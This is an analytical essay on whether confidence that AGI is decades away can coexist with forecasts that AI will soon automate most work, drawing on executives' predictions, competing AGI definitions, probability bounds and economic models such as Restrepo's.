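# Can One Believe Both That AGI Is Far Away and That AI Will Soon Automate Most Work?

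## The two claims and who makes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some differences between definitions matter a good deal, but this broad one will do to begin with. People who expect AGI within a few years naturally expect upheaval at work as well. Others are confident both that AGI is decades away and that AI will soon do a large share of what people now do for a living. It isn't obvious whether one person can believe both without contradiction.

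The *distant-AGI claim* is that AGI very probably won't exist before some date decades away. The *near-term automation claim* is that AI will very probably take over a stated large share of human work within about ten years. A person who thinks only that AGI might be far off, or that AI might take many jobs, makes neither claim, since those weaker views rarely conflict.

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, comes close to making the distant-AGI claim. In December 2025 he put the chance that current technology leads to AGI at 0 to 1 per cent, but he gave no date for AGI, as reported in Business Today's *‘$1.5 trillion bets’: IBM CEO sounds alarm on AI spending* (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, makes the near-term automation claim. In February 2026 he predicted that most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would be "fully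 automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. His forecast covers only work done at a computer, which excludes jobs such as nursing and roofing.

### What "taking over work" can mean

A paralegal in a law firm sorts documents by their relevance to a lawsuit, drafts routine letters, tracks filing deadlines, calls reluctant witnesses, and is accountable when an exhibit goes missing. Each piece of work is a *task*, and the whole job, including its responsibilities, is the *occupation*.

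Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, not whole jobs. In June 2026, AIChief reported, he called this "a very important distinction" and said that tasks are only the components of jobs. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a farming example that supports the distinction in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. When machines do 90 per cent of the job, the farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and output rises tenfold for the same labour.

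The same calculation applies to the paralegal. If software takes over a share *a* of the hours each case needs, a share 1 − *a* is left for her. If the firm's caseload also grows by a factor *D*, its need for paralegals changes by a factor of *D*(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.9, the firm keeps all its paralegals if cheaper legal work brings in ten times as many cases, and three in ten if it brings in three times as many. With *a* at 1, it needs none, however many cases come in. So "AI will do 90 per cent of the tasks" and "AI will do the occupation" are very different forecasts, even though 90 per cent is close to 100.

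Demand can grow enough to save an occupation. Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, gives the example of VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, which in 1979 began doing in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants quadrupled over the next forty years. But the example is weak evidence about a change that takes only two or three years.

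What machines could do also differs from what employers let them do. Automation of the paralegal's document review is *feasible* once a machine could do the review as well and as cheaply as she does, and *adopted* once her firm hands the review over. Adoption may lag feasibility by years, because the partners want evidence that the system works and someone has to rebuild the office routine around it. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that electricity took decades to show its full economic effect, partly because businesses first had to redesign warehouses and workflows. Early adoption in law was modest. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers and accountants were trying AI on document review and routine analysis, with marginal gains in productivity.

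*Displacement* means that the paralegal loses her job or some of her hours because of AI, whether or not the AI does the work as well as she did. Her firm might give her work to a worse system because it costs almost nothing. The Transformer article mentions its writer's relative, who lost a job because "AI could do it worse for free". Displacement may also affect people the firm never hires. In May 2025 Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn warned that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) lists junior paralegals among his examples. A firm can also adopt a great deal of automation without any displacement if *D* is large enough.

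A forecast that AI will "take the jobs" could mean any of these things. Some of them don't require AGI, which is a reason to find out what a forecaster means before accusing them of inconsistency.

### Forecasters who hold only one of the claims

Amodei made the best-known job forecast of the past two years in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. That would be heavy displacement, but the forecast concerns one tier of office work, which is well short of "most work".

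Amodei does not combine his jobs forecast with distant AGI. His essay of January 2026 describes "powerful AI": a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that can do whatever a person working remotely can do and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. He thought it could be one to two years away and saw "a very strong chance" of it within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted the sentence in which he makes both forecasts, the one about jobs over one to five years and the one about "AI that is more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years".

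If anything, Amodei has the opposite problem. Powerful AI, as he defines it, would be technologically able to do most or all jobs, so he has to explain why it would eliminate only half of entry-level jobs, and why so slowly. He answers that firms adopt technology later than they could, some of them by years. On his view, AI that could replace both our paralegal and the partner she works for would exist before their firm started using it.

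Amodei's account of displacement has since changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei was stressing that people would expand the 10 per cent of a job that machines leave them, but in June he was suggesting that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Both remarks are about what happens to workers once AI is capable, so neither brings him closer to the view that AGI is far away.

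Suleyman has also revised his February forecast, although its breadth and short deadline might make him look like a better candidate. *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in June he said AI would help office staff with parts of their work and that they would keep their jobs. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 he told a San Francisco conference that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. His February deadline fell between February and August 2027, so the outer limit has slipped by more than a year. His wording has also changed, since saying that models will exceed human performance on the paralegal's document review is close to a claim about feasibility, whereas "fully automated" sounded more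 like a claim about adoption.

Suleyman doesn't combine his forecast of superhuman office work by 2028 with a belief that AGI is far away, so he has nothing to reconcile. In the February interview he talked about "artificial capable intelligence", which TechRadar explains is his own term for the next step towards AGI, and he described his core mission at Microsoft as achieving superintelligence. In December he expected AI systems to become "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste". He gave no date for AGI in these remarks.

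Other people avoid the question, whatever they think about the date of AGI, because they reject near-term mass automation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that he still expects the jobs of the future to be radically different.

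### Who holds both

It is surprisingly hard to name a public figure who asserts both claims in full. Krishna comes fairly close, and his case is useful because he has given reasons for his views.

Krishna's doubts about AGI concern large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He thinks AGI will require fusing them with other knowledge technologies, according to the summary of his December 2025 interview in Spoken Goods' *Decoder with Nilay Patel*. In the same interview, which appeared as The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, he explained why these models are such good business. Earlier AI needed people to label large amounts of data for a single task and to repeat much of that work whenever the task changed, whereas one language model can serve many tasks with some tuning. "I'm not saying all tasks, but many," he added. Someone might therefore hold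 both beliefs, because a technology can be broad enough to be very useful in offices without being general.

His job forecasts are specific. *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (Ford, 2023) reports that in May 2023 he said IBM would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources. These functions then employed about 26,000 people, and he said he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of them over five years. That comes to about 7,800 jobs by 2028. In a Bloomberg interview reported by NE Herald, he expected half of call-centre, simple document-matching and internal help-desk jobs to disappear. He put overall displacement at 5 to 10 per cent, and also expected "much more hiring".

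So both of Krishna's claims are weaker than the two this report considers. A person could agree with him about language models and still expect AGI in 2035 from some new method. And losing a tenth of jobs, concentrated in call centres and help desks, is much less than automating most work. His statements do not appear to contradict each other. Any tension between the two claims should grow as the predicted share of automated work rises towards "most" and the predicted date of AGI moves later. Surveys that put both questions to the same people are probably a better place than executives' interviews to find someone who clearly holds both claims.

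### Acemoglu and Alexander in 2021

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a well-known related argument in *The Washington Post* in 2021, though he did not directly address whether the two claims are compatible. He wrote that people should fear what AI is now and stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". He said almost all progress so far had concentrated on narrow tasks and had little to do with "the imagined Artificial General Intelligence". But he considered the harm from narrow AI serious and called its effect on employment the "most ominous".

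Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. His main complaint was that Acemoglu had dismissed concerns about superintelligence on the grounds that AI is doing damage today, when present damage is no evidence against later danger. He compared this to arguing that because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100.

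Alexander also questioned how much damage there was. Acemoglu cited his own research on firms that take up AI and cut their hiring. The paper found that workplaces exposed to AI were reducing non-AI hiring, but it found no discernible relationship between AI exposure and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander still expected AI to cause unemployment "sometime soon", but he didn't think the data showed it yet.

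Alexander never accused Acemoglu of contradicting himself. That charge would need the further premise that large enough job losses require AGI or would soon lead to it. Readers later argued over something like this premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One objected that the climate comparison fails because future climate change is the present kind accelerated, whereas narrow AI need not turn into superintelligence. Alexander answered that the line between narrow and general AI is blurry. DeepMind had built a program that learned Go and then, with the same learning method, chess and shogi. It couldn't have learned to design rockets, but it was clearly more general than a formula that does one thing. He expected learning systems to keep becoming more general and thought the path to AGI was "pretty straight", though he allowed that motivation and attention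 might need a real breakthrough.

This disagreement bears more directly on the question than the original quarrel does. If Alexander is right about the path, each new block of work that AI takes over is some evidence that AGI is nearer, and anyone confident in both claims needs to explain how they fit together. If his reader is right, AI could automate most work soon even if AGI is far away.

Acemoglu is no longer a very good example of someone who holds both beliefs, and may never have been. His 2021 article described existing harm and did not predict that AI would take over most work. In late 2024 he estimated that AI would be ready to take over or heavily aid only about 5 per cent of jobs in the following decade. His work on the economics of automation explains how a technology of limited ability could still hurt workers.

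### AI in December 2026

Today's systems are far more capable than those Acemoglu and Alexander discussed. They have solved some famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Axios reported that AI was already doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products in January. Jobs have changed more slowly. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that Claude, the company's model, does not handle all the tasks in any single occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue. He found no material rise in unemployment from AI, though hiring of young workers in the most exposed jobs had softened.

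Some people think that automating most work would require general intelligence, so anyone who expects that automation soon should also expect AGI soon. Others think that many specialised systems, each competent at a limited set of tasks, could do most work without AGI. Still others point out that employers can cut jobs before machines are able to do them, in which case the job losses are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Sceptics doubt that anyone can justify confidence in either forecast. All of them have to consider how long partial automation could last before it led to AGI. But first we need to settle what the two claims would have to mean to contradict each other.

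## When the two claims contradict each other

The two claims contradict each other if AI cannot automate most work until AGI exists. This follows from some definitions of AGI but not from others. This section therefore covers the definitions first, and then some probability theory, because people who make these claims are usually confident rather than certain.

Here, work counts as automated only when machines have taken it over and do it about as well and as cheaply as people did. Replacing people with worse systems doesn't count, because it provides little evidence about AGI.

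### Which definitions make automation count as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI based on work is in OpenAI's Charter, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates to 2018. The Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Systems" is plural, so a thousand specialised programs could qualify together, and "most" allows for plenty of work that machines still do badly. If machines did nearly all paid work better than people and with little supervision, AGI in this sense would exist. Machines that only matched people, or needed someone to check their output, might automate most work without meeting the definition.

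Automating most office work, however, might fall short of AGI even on OpenAI's definition. If office work made up 60 per cent of the value of all work, machines would have to take over more than five-sixths of it before they were doing most economically valuable work.

In the spring of 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, was given a much stricter definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

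Automating most office work would not meet that standard. A machine as good as the median paralegal could take over paralegal work without matching the best tenth of paralegals, and falling short in even one occupation is enough to keep a system from counting as AGI. The panel's median expert, who expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, could therefore expect a lot of automation first without contradiction. Under the cost condition, a system that cost four times as much as the paralegal could also count as AGI, but hardly any firm would buy it, so AGI could arrive without automating much work.

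Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His "full AGI" would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a similar wording from Legg, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", and complains that it lowers the standard the two had discussed a year earlier.

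A single agent that did nearly all paid work would almost certainly be Minimal AGI, because that work includes most of what ordinary people use their minds for, but a large collection of separate programs that did the same work might not be. Minimal AGI would not necessarily automate much skilled work, because it only has to match a typical person, who can't draft a merger agreement.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, rejects work as a measure of intelligence. His definition of AGI, which appears in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, is a system that learns new skills as efficiently as people do. If two programs reviewed legal documents equally well, but one needed fifty examples to learn the job and the other fifty million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided that both started with the same knowledge. Developers with unlimited training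 data can "buy" skill, in ARC Prize's word, which hides how poorly the system generalises.

The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet traces the disagreement to two founders of the field. He associates Marvin Minsky with the view that AI is about automating tasks people already do, and John McCarthy with the view that it is about solving new problems without preparation. Chollet prefers McCarthy's view, under which developers could in principle automate every existing job by training systems on enough data and still not have AGI. This is not a contradiction, though it might be impossible in practice if jobs keep changing faster than anyone can collect the training data.

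A definition of AGI based on psychology can require abilities that many jobs don't. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and give equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, long-term memory and hearing. A system must score 100 per cent to count as AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero on storing long-term memories. Software that can't keep a musical beat would fail one of the tests, but a firm could still use it to automate its whole back office. The paper calls its target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and doesn't offer it as a predictor of automation.

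| Whose definition | What counts as AGI | Would near-total automation of work entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work | Yes, unless the machines only match people or need close supervision |
| Forecasting Research Institute | One system that beats top professionals at 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times human cost | Only if a single system does the work, to that standard |
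| Legg (Minimal AGI) | One agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people perform | Almost, if one agent does the work; not if many programs share it |
| Chollet | A system that learns as efficiently as people | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI with the full cognitive profile of a well-educated adult | No |

These differences already affect whether existing systems count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions of AGI as good performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under psychological and learning-based definitions, and it could not be judged under work-based definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

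Economists have reason to define AGI by the work machines can do. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend one such definition because it makes a rigorous discussion of AGI's effects possible. Aguilera Briones objects that economic value isn't a cognitive property, since a firm may switch to a machine because it is cheaper or easier to scale up, whether or not it thinks as well as a person. A work-based definition also makes it hard to hold both of our claims. If AGI just means machines that can do most work, then "AGI is decades away" means that machines won't be able to do most work for decades, which comes very close to denying that AI will soon automate most work.

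Under the loosest definitions of AGI, the claim that it is far away is already false. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that the AI model Astra met its definition of "competent AGI", which covers systems that are effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind sets a higher bar for the same term. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI put AI one level lower, at "emerging". People who say AGI is decades away clearly aren't using Forrester's definition.

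Agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't end the argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but they also find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. This leaves the question of what someone is committed to when the definition is fixed and automation doesn't strictly entail AGI.

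### What confidence in both claims commits a person to

A person might be 90 per cent sure that there will be no AGI before 2045 (claim A) and 80 per cent sure that AI will have automated most office work by 2031 (claim B). These numbers are invented, but they seem a fair reading of "very probably".

There is a 10 per cent chance that A is false and a 20 per cent chance that B is false. Even if these two failures never happen together, they account for only 30 per cent of the possibilities, and both claims are true in the remaining 70. The general rule is

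P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

So this person has to give at least 70 per cent to a fairly specific future, in which AI does most office work by 2031 and nobody has built AGI by 2045. Dividing by the probability of B gives the chance of A in the worlds where the automation happens:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) ≥ 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875.

If machines are doing most office work in 2031, the person must still be at least 87.5 per cent sure that AGI will not arrive for another 14 years.

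For our forecaster, the mass automation of offices can hardly count as evidence about AGI. The forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance of AGI before 2045, and learning that B has come true can raise this to 12.5 per cent at most. Scott Alexander's view, that learning systems are on a fairly straight path to general ones, suggests a much larger increase. Someone who shares his view has to give up at least one of the forecaster's two probabilities.

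The same reasoning gives a ceiling on P(A). Let *q* be the chance of AGI before 2045 if B happens. AGI before 2045 then has a probability of at least *q* × P(B), which means that

P(A) ≤ 1 − *q* × P(B).

If B entails AGI, *q* is 1, and a person who is 80 per cent sure of B can be at most 20 per cent sure of A. If AGI before 2045 is only 50 per cent likely given B, that person can be at most 60 per cent sure of A, which is still well below 90 per cent.

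| Chance of AGI before 2045 if most office work is automated by 2031 | Highest P(A) when P(B) is 80% | Highest P(A) when P(B) is 60% | Highest P(A) when P(B) is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 25% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The bottom row shows that people who are unsure enough can hold both views without contradiction, even under strict entailment. Someone can give 40 per cent to mass office automation by 2031 and 60 per cent to no AGI before 2045 without breaking the rules of probability, even if that automation would guarantee AGI before 2045. Under entailment, the two probabilities conflict only if they add up to more than 100 per cent.

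A bet shows why breaking the rule is a mistake and not just an unusual opinion. Suppose a bookmaker sells our forecaster a 90-cent ticket that pays a dollar if A is true and an 80-cent ticket that pays a dollar if B is true. Both prices are fair by the forecaster's own probabilities. But if B entails AGI, at most one ticket can pay, so the forecaster has spent $1.70 to get back a dollar at most.

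Most real disagreements about the two claims won't involve a contradiction. The forecaster who gives them 90 and 80 per cent can make the forecasts consistent by setting *q* at 10 per cent. A critic who thinks 10 per cent is far too low has to argue for a higher number, using evidence about what office work involves and how AI develops. The critic is then calling the forecast implausible, and the forecaster might have a good reply. The forecasts contradict each other only if the forecaster also accepts a *q* above 12.5 per cent, or uses a definition under which automating most work is AGI.

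People are probably more likely to contradict themselves by accident than to assert the contradiction outright. A person asked separately about AGI, about office jobs and about whether mass automation would bring AGI closer might well answer "90 per cent no", "80 per cent yes" and "yes, a lot". Each answer sounds moderate, but the three are inconsistent if "a lot" means that mass automation would raise the chance of AGI before 2045 to even one in five.

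### Changing the share of work and the dates

The share of work that B covers affects both P(B) and *q*. A forecast that AI will automate nearly all office work can't be more probable than a forecast that it will automate most of it, because the larger share includes the smaller. So P(B) should fall as the share rises, which eases the conflict. But *q* should rise, because a machine that can do the hardest tenth of the work is presumably closer to AGI than one that can do only the routine half.

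Some illustrative numbers show which effect tends to be larger. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that AI will automate a third of office tasks, so P(B) is 90 per cent, and thinks that AGI before 2045 would still have only a 10 per cent chance if that happened, so *q* is 10 per cent. The ceiling on P(A) is then 91 per cent, and the two claims are easily compatible. Now suppose the forecast covers nearly all office work, with P(B) at 70 per cent and *q* at 90 per cent. The ceiling drops to 37 per cent, even though the forecaster is less sure about automation. IBM's Arvind Krishna expected AI to displace 5 to 10 per cent of jobs, which is easily compatible with AGI being far away.

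If physical work is included, the result depends more on the definition of AGI. Machines that do nearly all work of every kind better than people are AGI by OpenAI's definition, so *q* is 1. Someone using Chollet's definition could still set *q* lower.

Even if automating most work entails AGI, the two claims can both be true, depending on their dates. Suppose someone predicts that most work will be automated by the end of 2031 and that AGI won't arrive before 2030. Both predictions come true if automation and AGI arrive together in early 2031. The predictions contradict each other only when the deadline for automation falls before the earliest date predicted for AGI.

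The longer the gap, the lower the yearly chance of AGI must be for the same level of confidence. Someone who thinks this chance is the same each year must put it below 1 per cent to be at least 87.5 per cent sure that AGI will not arrive in the 14 years after B. If the second claim were only "no AGI before 2035", the gap would be four years and the yearly chance could be as high as 3.3 per cent. For "no AGI before 2060", it would have to be under half a per cent.

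These yearly figures may be the easiest way to test one's own beliefs. The test is to estimate the chance that AGI arrives within twelve months in an economy where AI already does most office work and companies earn enormous sums from it. Someone who answers 5 per cent, and expects that to hold each year, gets a 49 per cent chance of reaching 2045 without AGI. With P(B) at 80 per cent, P(A) can then be at most 59 per cent. An answer of 10 per cent a year lowers that maximum to 38 per cent.

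### RethinkX and work without "sapient" machines

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, makes an unusually bold version of the automation claim and separates it from AGI. Its *Myth* (2026), published in June, predicts that by the 2040s there will be virtually nothing a person can do that a machine can't do better and more cheaply. It says this will be true even if no machine ever has "fully sapient" general intelligence. It argues that this automation requires only a collection of narrow but very capable systems, joined to robot bodies where the work is physical. It calls the date of AGI "a genuinely open and separate debate".

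If AGI is defined by the work it can do, it isn't separate from the automation of most work. The machines RethinkX predicts, which would do virtually everything better and more cheaply than people, would outperform people at most economically valuable work and so meet OpenAI's definition. That definition refers to "systems", so a collection of narrow ones would count. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that such machines will arrive before 2050 can therefore be at most 20 per cent sure that AGI, in OpenAI's sense, will not.

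RethinkX is right that automation doesn't depend on consciousness. It reasonably objects to people who picture a sentient machine, hear that one is decades away, and conclude that their jobs are safe. But none of the five definitions in the table mentions sentience. RethinkX treats consciousness and general intelligence as much the same distraction, when only consciousness is clearly irrelevant to how well a machine can do a job.

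Hendrycks and colleagues have a better term for what RethinkX describes. They use "Replacement AI" for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They distinguish it from AGI and say it could arrive before or after AGI. Using these terms, a person can expect Replacement AI soon and AGI later without contradiction, at least in theory.

The two claims are harder to reconcile if "virtually nothing" is meant literally. People can learn an unfamiliar job from a few days' instruction and remember next month what a client said today. If machines do these things better too, it's difficult to see which cognitive ability is still missing. The machines would seem to satisfy Chollet's definition as well, or at least the only remaining objection would be that the abilities are divided among many systems. RethinkX also says that AGI would "accelerate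 and deepen everything" if it came, which suggests that it expects the narrow systems to leave something undone. A more modest forecast, that machines will do nearly all the tasks in today's jobs, would fit its argument better and leave more room for AGI to be a separate matter.

RethinkX's argument about the early years supports automation less than it seems to. It points out that firms can deploy robots sooner if people operate them remotely where the robots' own AI isn't good enough. That may be true, but people are then still doing some of the warehouse's work from somewhere else, and the robots aren't "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's sense.

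RethinkX leaves the date of AGI open, so it doesn't contradict itself. Someone who combined its automation forecast with "no AGI before 2060" would need to specify a definition of AGI, and it couldn't be OpenAI's, because the two claims contradict each other under that definition.

### AGI without full automation

Even once AGI exists, it may not do all the work. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gives a reason why in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which models an economy that has AGI and a growing but finite supply of computing power, or compute.

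In the model, people or computers can do any given kind of work. The amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*,

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute that firms devote to the task, and *α* is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If *α* is infinite, no machine can do the task. AGI exists once *α* is finite for every kind of work, physical work included. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI's, because one valuable task that machines can't do at any price is enough to rule AGI out. It is also purely a standard of feasibility, and a finite *α* can still be very large.

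Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests hospitality, the arts, design, judicial work and academic economics as possible examples.

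He proves that firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people did it, its quantity would stay fixed while computers produced more of everything else, and growth would stall. Firms don't have to spend compute on supplementary work, so people can keep doing it. A firm compares a worker's wage with the value of the compute needed to replace them. Suppose replicating an hour of a waiter's work takes 100 units of compute, and each unit could earn 50 cents elsewhere. The machine waiter then costs $50 an hour, so a restaurant that can hire a person for $20 an hour does so, however good the machine is.

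In the model, compute never becomes cheap enough for machines to take the waiter's job too. Extra compute can always produce something in the automated part of the economy, so its value stays above a fixed floor. Wages in the remaining human work stay below the cost of automating it. The waiter keeps the job but doesn't share in growth, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

The press has overstated this result. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents it as a prediction about most human work. Restrepo proves only that some supplementary work *may* stay with people, and he calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work might never be automated. If all work were bottleneck work, firms would automate all of it. He also says his examples are illustrative. They include customer support, which Krishna expected AI to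 take over early. A low value of *α* would explain why, because firms also automate supplementary work when it is cheap enough to do so.

The model does establish that AGI needn't imply complete automation, even if AGI is defined entirely in terms of work. Automation can also lag behind AGI. Restrepo shows that firms automate a task as soon as it becomes feasible if compute is plentiful, but only some time later if compute is scarce. A country could therefore have AGI for years while most of its people kept their jobs, so high employment in 2040 wouldn't prove that AGI was still far away.

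This makes it harder for the forecaster to be 90 per cent sure of A and 80 per cent sure of B. The 87.5 per cent was the minimum probability of A given B, and it is reached only if AGI before 2045 is impossible when office automation misses its 2031 deadline. But AGI might exist and be too expensive to use widely, or it might arrive in the late 2030s after a slow start. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI before 2045 a 20 per cent chance if B fails. To keep the overall chance at 10 per cent, the chance if B succeeds can be only 7.5 per cent. The forecaster would have to believe that AGI before 2045 is less likely if AI takes over most office work by 2031 than if it doesn't.

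## The view that broad automation needs general intelligence

Anyone who is very confident in both claims has to believe that mass automation of office work would barely raise the chance of AGI. Many people who follow AI find this implausible. They think most jobs depend on the abilities AI still lacks, so the same gaps that delay AGI also prevent AI from automating most jobs.

If this view is right, the forecaster must revise their probabilities a great deal. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of AGI before 2045 if AI automates most office work by 2031. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that there will be no AGI before 2045 can then give that automation at most an 11 per cent chance. AGI here has its broad sense, which includes the ability to learn a job by doing it, and automation means feasible automation of whole occupations.

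### AI-complete problems

The argument is much older than language models. In the 1980s AI researchers began to call a problem "AI-complete" if only a generally intelligent machine could solve it. They adapted the term from computer science, where an efficient solution to an "NP-complete" problem would yield efficient solutions to a whole class of other problems. The analogy is loose, because nobody has proved that translation, for example, is as hard as everything else a mind does.

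Translation was a standard example. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. The pen must be a playpen, since a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge to work out such things. People made similar claims about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing chess.

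IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Translation programs later became good enough for everyday use, though they could not do most other things a translator can do. So the standard reply to the claim that a task needs general intelligence is that people are bad at judging this. They have only seen generally intelligent beings do the task, and they assume there is no other way.

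Chess supports this reply better than translation does. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it also turned out to be very good at predicting text and generating images. So the attempt to solve translation produced a big step towards general AI, roughly as the idea of an AI-complete problem would suggest.

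A whole occupation is also a better candidate for an AI-complete problem than chess, because people's work changes while the rules of chess stay fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, relied on this in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), where he concluded that AI wasn't causing the high unemployment that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He pointed out that when machines took over most farm work, the workers found other jobs. The question was why people had stopped finding new jobs, and AI hadn't improved nearly enough to explain that. For AI to cause lasting mass unemployment, he argued, it would have to overtake people at steadily higher levels of ability, until many could do nothing that a machine couldn't do more cheaply.

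Yudkowsky was writing about displacement, but his argument also shows that the near-term automation claim is ambiguous. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, so machines have already automated most work as it stood in 1800. If "most human work" means most of what people do today, a large set of specialised systems might be enough to automate it. If it means most of what people will be doing at the forecast date, AI has to learn new work about as fast as people move into it, which is close to what François Chollet means by general intelligence. The second forecast is much harder to reconcile with the belief that AGI is far away.

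### Bricken, Douglas and Patel in 2025

In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas took the opposite side. Bricken said we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years "even if AI progress totally stalls" and the models "don't have general intelligence". He thought this would be true even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model".

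Neither Douglas nor Bricken predicted that AI progress would stall. Douglas thought a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years and close to certain within five. But someone who holds both claims needs Bricken's hypothetical world to be possible, where research gets no closer to AGI and companies automate office work anyway.

They were relying on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. By 2025 this had worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Douglas said models did well wherever developers could give them a good feedback loop and struggled elsewhere. Companies would extend the method to the rest of office work by collecting data on how people do it. He imagined training a model on "every screen in America" and then setting it much longer exercises.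 He thought the existing algorithms would suffice given enough of the right data, and that the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries.

Patel (2025) disagreed in an essay that June, writing that if AI progress stopped, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast, and he rated them five out of ten at these jobs. A model would start to match his taste after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost all of this when the session ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things over months. He called the ability the models lacked *continual learning*, which means improving on the job from experience and feedback.

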